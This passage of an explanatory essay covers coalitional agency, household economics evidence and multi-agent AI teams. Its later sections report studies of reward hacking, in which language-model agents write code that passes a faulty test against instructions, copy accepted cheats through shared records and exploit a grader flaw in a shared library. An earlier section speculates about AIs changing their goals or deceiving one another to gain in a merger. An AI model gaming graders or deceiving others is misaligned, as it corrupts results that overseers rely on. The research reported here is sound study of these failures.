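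That safety can leave every member worse off than a compromise would. Suppose Alice's favourite plan is worth 10 to her and nothing to Bob, Bob's favourite is worth 10 to him and nothing to her, and a compromise is worth 7 to each. If both vote honestly, each expects 5. If both vote for the compromise, each gets 7, but either could then switch back to their favourite and expect 8.5. Ngo hopes that members will bargain their way to such compromises and gradually form larger coalitions. To do this they need enforceable promises, and he notes that they would also have a reason to start from extreme positions to win concessions.

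His central conjecture, the coalitional agency hypothesis, is that expected-utility maximisers who bargain over procedures would often arrive at something like this combination of market, auction and vote. The market's prices would then be the agent's beliefs, and the result of the vote would be its goals. He hasn't proved this and describes the work as vague and tentative. He sees Critch's theorem as a hint that bargaining leads to prediction markets, because under the theorem, as in a prediction market, influence shifts towards better forecasters. But Critch assumed that the owners already knew each other's beliefs, and listed how to get honest reports as an unsolved problem.

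### Could two machines simply merge?

Ngo argued that merging AIs may have no safe way to reach a Pareto-efficient point, in reply to the commenter who expected them to reach one. If a married couple divide their decisions and can't always consult each other, some of their choices will conflict. They could avoid this by letting one spouse decide everything in both their interests, but the other would have to trust that spouse to keep doing so. Ngo concludes that agents who can only combine in ways they trust need a standard of rationality other than Pareto efficiency.

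Dai thinks two AI systems could solve the trust problem by jointly building a successor, checking its code as they build it, and then handing over their resources and shutting down. Ngo answered that this works only if the code contains a utility function that both can read, which a large neural network may not have. A system could also change its own goals before the merger to get a better deal. If the two were dividing a cake, for instance, one could turn itself into an agent that really would be furious without a larger share.

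Dai suggested basing the merger on each system's original goals, which the other might infer from records of its training. He also expected advanced systems to find ways to reveal their internals to each other under agreed conditions. Ngo doubted that a system could reliably detect deception by an equally intelligent one, which could put just as much effort into deceiving it. Neither has a proof, and the answer may depend on whether inspecting such systems becomes easier than disguising them.

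Ngo and Dai agreed more about which agents merge easily. Ngo thinks this depends more on whether an agent's goals are easy to read than on whether it maximises expected utility. Companies can merge because they have a fairly simple aim, making money for shareholders, and royal marriages could unite countries because they needed to satisfy only the royal families. Dai worries that this will pressure people, and AI systems that share their values, to simplify their goals before they understand them.

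Other critics see no need for coalitions. One pointed out that a basic chess program has clearly separate beliefs and goals but no subagents. The same critic thought that a coalition that prefers fair bargains would be unstable, because its members might choose a leader at random and so return to maximising expected utility. Ngo replied that a random leader is far from Pareto-efficient. He is right when sharing creates extra value. If two members share a cake and each one's utility is the square root of their portion, an equal split gives each about 0.71, while a random leader who takes the whole cake gives each an expected ½. But if every slice is worth the same, both arrangements give each member ½, so his reply fails.

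### Markets inside a machine

*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) continues formal work on parts of Ngo's design, proposing AI systems that choose actions through an internal market. In the simpler version, small programs bid for control much as hypotheses do in the auction for bounded inductive agents, but each winner can later sell control to another program. If a program pays 3 for control, earns a reward of 1 and sells control to the next program for 4, it makes a profit of 2. In equilibrium, each program bids what control is worth. The paper reports that earlier researchers had proved that a version with a different auction rule has an equilibrium in which the whole system follows the best possible policy.

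Their second version divides the world into separate goods, so no program has to price everything at once. They assume some method can find market-clearing prices, which can be very hard to compute.

Both versions combine skill and information scattered among the programs, but the programs all profit from the same reward, so they have no disagreement about values. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest that consumers with different tastes could replace the single reward by bidding for the states of the world they like. Each consumer's influence would then depend on its budget, so whoever set the budgets would have to decide how much weight each consumer should get, a question Harsanyi's theorem leaves open.

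## Evidence from households and teams of AI agents

Couples who share a budget also have to settle how much weight to give each partner's preferences. If Alice wants coffee and Bob wants tea, what they buy depends on whose preferences count for more, and that may change when one of them finds a better job. If couples make inconsistent choices and people who live alone don't, the likely cause is that two people are choosing.

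### One utility function or two

The unitary model treats a household as a single shopper with one utility function. The collective model gives each member a separate utility function and assumes only that the household's choices are Pareto-efficient. A collective household of two maximises

u₁ + μu₂,

where μ is the weight on the second person's wishes. If μ never changes, this sum works as a single utility function and the two models agree. They differ when μ varies with prices or with who brings in the money.

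The unitary model predicts that a shopper's responses to price changes are symmetric if her income is adjusted after each change to keep her exactly as well off as before. If raising the price of tea by a penny makes her buy 3 more coffees a year, raising the price of coffee by a penny must make her buy 3 more teas. In a couple, a price change can also shift μ and break this symmetry. If a higher tea price weakens Bob's position, the couple may buy 5 more coffees instead of 3, while a higher coffee price still makes them buy only 3 more teas.

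Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, worked out what such mismatches can look like. In a collective household of two, the response of good i to the price of good j has the form

s<sub>ij</sub> + v<sub>i</sub>m<sub>j</sub>.

The first part stays the same when we swap i and j, as it does for a single shopper. In the second part, m<sub>j</sub> is how much a change in the price of good j shifts μ, and v<sub>i</sub> is how much a shift in μ changes purchases of good i. Any difference that appears when we swap i and j must come through the same μ, so with enough goods, purchase data can contradict the model.

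Browning and Chiappori tested the unitary and collective models on Canadian household budget surveys. They rejected the unitary model for couples but could not reject it for single people, nor could they reject the collective model for couples. The surveys covered different households each year, so the economists had to assume a mathematical form for people's tastes, and a wrong form can make a correct model fail the test.

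### Russian couples

Afriat's test, which looks for circles in a record of purchases, needs no such assumption, but its result has to be interpreted differently when the shopper is a couple. The shopper who bought 4 coffees and 1 tea when coffee was expensive, and 1 coffee and 4 teas when tea was expensive, failed the test. Suppose this shopper was really a couple, Alice and Bob. Alice drinks only coffee and Bob drinks only tea. She controlled £8 of their £9 in the first week, he controlled £8 in the second, and each spent their own money on the only drink they like. In each week, neither could have had more without the other having less, so the couple fit the collective model.

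Alice and Bob have still wasted a lot, because each had the money in the week when their own drink cost £2. If they had swapped weeks, Alice would have had 8½ coffees in total instead of 5, and Bob 8½ teas instead of 5. The collective model requires efficiency only within each week, so a couple can pass its test and still miss gains that depend on a promise made one week and kept the next.

Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2009), in *Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making*, applied tests of this kind to 108 single people and 148 couples in Russia. All the adults had jobs, and none of the households included children. A survey recorded their purchases of 21 kinds of goods in eight rounds between 1994 and 2003. All 108 single people passed the unitary test, but 31 of the couples failed it. All the couples passed the collective test.

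To see how far the weights had to shift, Cherchye and colleagues assumed that in each round one partner controlled a smaller share of the money and the other the rest. They then looked for a way to assign the shares across rounds that left both partners' choices free of circles. They also simulated couples who spent the same budgets at random.

| Smaller share of the money | Real couples who fail | Random couples who fail |
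| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (same as the unitary model) | 31 of 148 (21%) | 12.6% |
| 49% | 16 (11%) | 10.2% |
| 47% | 5 (3%) | 5.9% |
| 40% | 0 | 2.2% |
| 0% | 0 | 0.05% |

Shares that move between 47% and 53% explain 26 of the 31 failures, so small changes in influence would account for most of them. The last column makes it hard to conclude much more, because real couples failed the unitary test more often than random ones, and random couples almost always passed the looser tests. At a smaller share of 40%, 148 random couples would produce about three failures on average, so finding none among the real couples is only modest evidence that they choose efficiently.

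The difference between couples and single people is more convincing. If the 108 single people had spent at random, with the same chance of contradicting themselves as the random couples, about 14 would have failed. The prices were regional averages, which can create false contradictions, as the coffee and tea coupons did, but such errors should have affected single people too.

### Millet and mistrust

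A household may divide its money well but earn less than it could. Researchers can check for lost earnings on farms, especially where husbands and wives each control their own plots.

Suppose two identical plots each yield 10√d baskets of millet from d days of work, and a couple has 100 days to spend. With 64 days on his plot and 36 on hers, they harvest 80 + 60 = 140 baskets. With 50 days on each, they would harvest about 141. She could give him enough millet to make up for his smaller harvest and still have more than before. So in a Pareto-efficient household, similar plots planted with the same crop should have similar yields no matter who controls them. This is true whatever the two people want and however they bargain.

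In *Gender, Agricultural Production and the Theory of the Household*, Udry (1995) tested this with a survey of 150 households in six villages in Burkina Faso. For three seasons, interviewers visited about every ten days and recorded the work, fertiliser and harvest on each plot. Udry compared plots that members of the same household had planted with the same crop in the same year. Yields were about 30% lower on the women's plots, because the men's plots received more labour and fertiliser per acre.

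The published article, Udry (1996), estimates that poor allocation loses about 6% of output. The millet example shows why this loss can be so much smaller than the 30% gap in yields. The woman's plot yields 25% less than the man's, but the couple loses only 1% of its harvest. In *Gender Differentials in Farm Productivity*, Alderman, Hoddinott and colleagues estimated from plot data in Burkina Faso that better allocation could raise the value of output by 10 to 20%. Either loss would matter to families with an average income below $100 a person.

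These households are missing a gain, though nobody is pumping money out of them. They therefore fall short of strong efficiency in the same way as the veto committee that turned down two good offers. One possible reason is the trouble John and David had with their contract. A husband who works on his wife's plot has to trust her to give him some of the millet months later.

Rangel and Thomas (2020), in *Decision-Making in Complex Households*, found a serious problem with the test. They used a 2014 survey of Burkina Faso and again found lower yields on women's plots, but plots belonging to the same person also failed the test. Mistrust between partners can't explain a difference between one farmer's own fields. More likely, the fields differ in ways the survey didn't record. For example, women leave their land fallow less often, which makes it less fertile.

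The same households' consumption looked efficient. Rangel and Thomas measured each person's influence by the land they owned by title or inheritance, and counted the decision-makers using the way purchases responded to prices. Purchases were consistent with two decision-makers in households headed by one couple without adult sons, and with up to three in larger households, such as those where a man had several wives. Rangel and Thomas acknowledge that other researchers reached a different conclusion using consumption data from a survey of about 500 households in one northern province.

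Udry's finding about yields has therefore held up better than the conclusion that households waste output. Nikiema and Bitibale (2024) report in *Gender Gap in Agricultural Productivity and Differences in Crop Choice* that researchers haven't settled whether observed or unobserved factors produce the gender gap. If one person fails the test alone, we can't blame a household's failure on its having several members. Unlike the shopping tests, though, the farm studies show how to look for waste without knowing anyone's preferences.

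### Five ways to organise a team

Economists cannot randomly assign families to have one member make the decisions or to have all members decide together, but researchers studying AI agents can hold the task, the model and the amount of computation fixed and change only which agents communicate with each other.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did this for nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each agent was a model that could use tools such as web search. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

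- Independent: the agents work alone, and a program joins their answers together without checking one against another.
- Centralised: one agent hands out the work, reviews the results and combines them.
- Decentralised: the agents debate with one another until they agree.
- Hybrid: one agent is in charge, but the others can also talk among themselves.

The best design depended on the task. The table shows average success rates for three of the five designs.

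| Task | One agent | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| Office work | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% | 49% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% |

In financial analysis, one agent could read news about regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. Crafting an object in the game Minecraft involves steps that have to be done in order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took no time to find and every agent could already see the inventory.

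A sixth set of tasks involved typing commands to a computer. Independent agents did about as well as one agent (35% against 34%), and a centralised team did worse (28%). Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks each for this set and for software repair, so small differences on those two sets mean little.

In the game with two coins, the centre saw both coins without using any resources, so it could never do worse than Ann and Bob. Here, the agents had to use part of a fixed budget to tell one another what they had found. A centralised team took about 28 turns per task, compared with about 7 for a single agent, so each team member had less of the budget left for its own reasoning. Averaged over all six sets, decentralised teams succeeded 47.7% of the time, single agents 46.6% and centralised teams 46.3%.

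Larger teams have more messages to pass. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how many tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process) each agent used while a team built applications. Use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, and in larger teams both use per agent and total use rose.

Kim and colleagues also studied how errors spread, and their best-known figures put "error amplification" at 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how often teams give wrong answers. Independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents (63% of tasks compared with 53%). After Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams, error amplification on its own didn't significantly predict success.

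Their most reliable finding was that teams add little when a single agent already succeeds more than roughly 45% of the time. The models date from 2025, and stronger models now exceed that rate on many more tasks. A team may still save time on such tasks, but success rates don't measure time saved.

All the agents in a team had the same task, so they were a team in Radner's sense. The experiment therefore covers scattered information and control, but not groups whose members want different things. It also doesn't test coherence, since a team can fail at crafting without its choices ever forming a cycle. No one planted a fault or attacked the agent in charge, so the results concern ordinary mistakes and don't show how the designs cope with the surprises Ngo has in mind.

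### A cheat that spreads

Ngo thinks distributed agents are more robust because no single fault can stop them all. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) planted a fault and observed the effects. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs. Agents could honestly submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. They cheated if they wrote code to return the wrong answer that the test required. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

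Vaid then put agents into teams that shared a record of their submissions. The record marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw a cheating submission marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Part of this effect came from the approval, not the teammates. Single agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases after reading one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In these teams, the automatic check acted as a small central controller. Its faulty approval reached everyone who read the record, much like false orders over the dispatcher's radio. Such a fault can't show that distributed control is fragile, because acceptance was the one decision the team didn't distribute.

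In another experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, but this time nobody marked any of it as accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

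So a fault can spread far through a network with no agent in charge, although most agents were still honest when the experiment ended. The spread also depended on the problem, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Vaid did not run a comparable network with a leader, so we can't tell whether central control would have done better. A leader might have recognised the cheat and stopped it in the first round, or approved it and passed it to all 256 agents at once.

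In a smaller experiment, good central judgement did not stop agents from cheating. An AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw it cheated anyway, having learned a method that passed the test.

Useful discoveries and bad ideas spread between agents by the same route, which makes the trade-off between efficiency and robustness harder to escape. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical problems and shared what they learned in a common library. They had correctly solved 37 problems in just under an hour when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through the library, and within 27 minutes the group had apparently solved the other 34. This was a single case with no comparison group, but it shows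 how fast a bad idea can spread through a shared library.

Agents that forget may be harder to corrupt. Vaid also gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of the agents shown an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those shown none. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. The drawback is that fresh agents also lack whatever else the first agent learned.

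Warnings also helped if they came before a cheat was recorded as accepted. When an honest agent named the faulty test in the team's chat, 20% of agents still copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one already recorded as accepted. In the large networks, cheating was at 12% after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30% without them.

Nearly all the agents in each team ran the same model, so a trick that fooled one was likely to fool the others. Behavior differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in every one. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may change with the setting, because Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's. A team of several models might include one that doesn't fall for the same trick, but it would protect the others only if they heard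 from it before the cheat was accepted.
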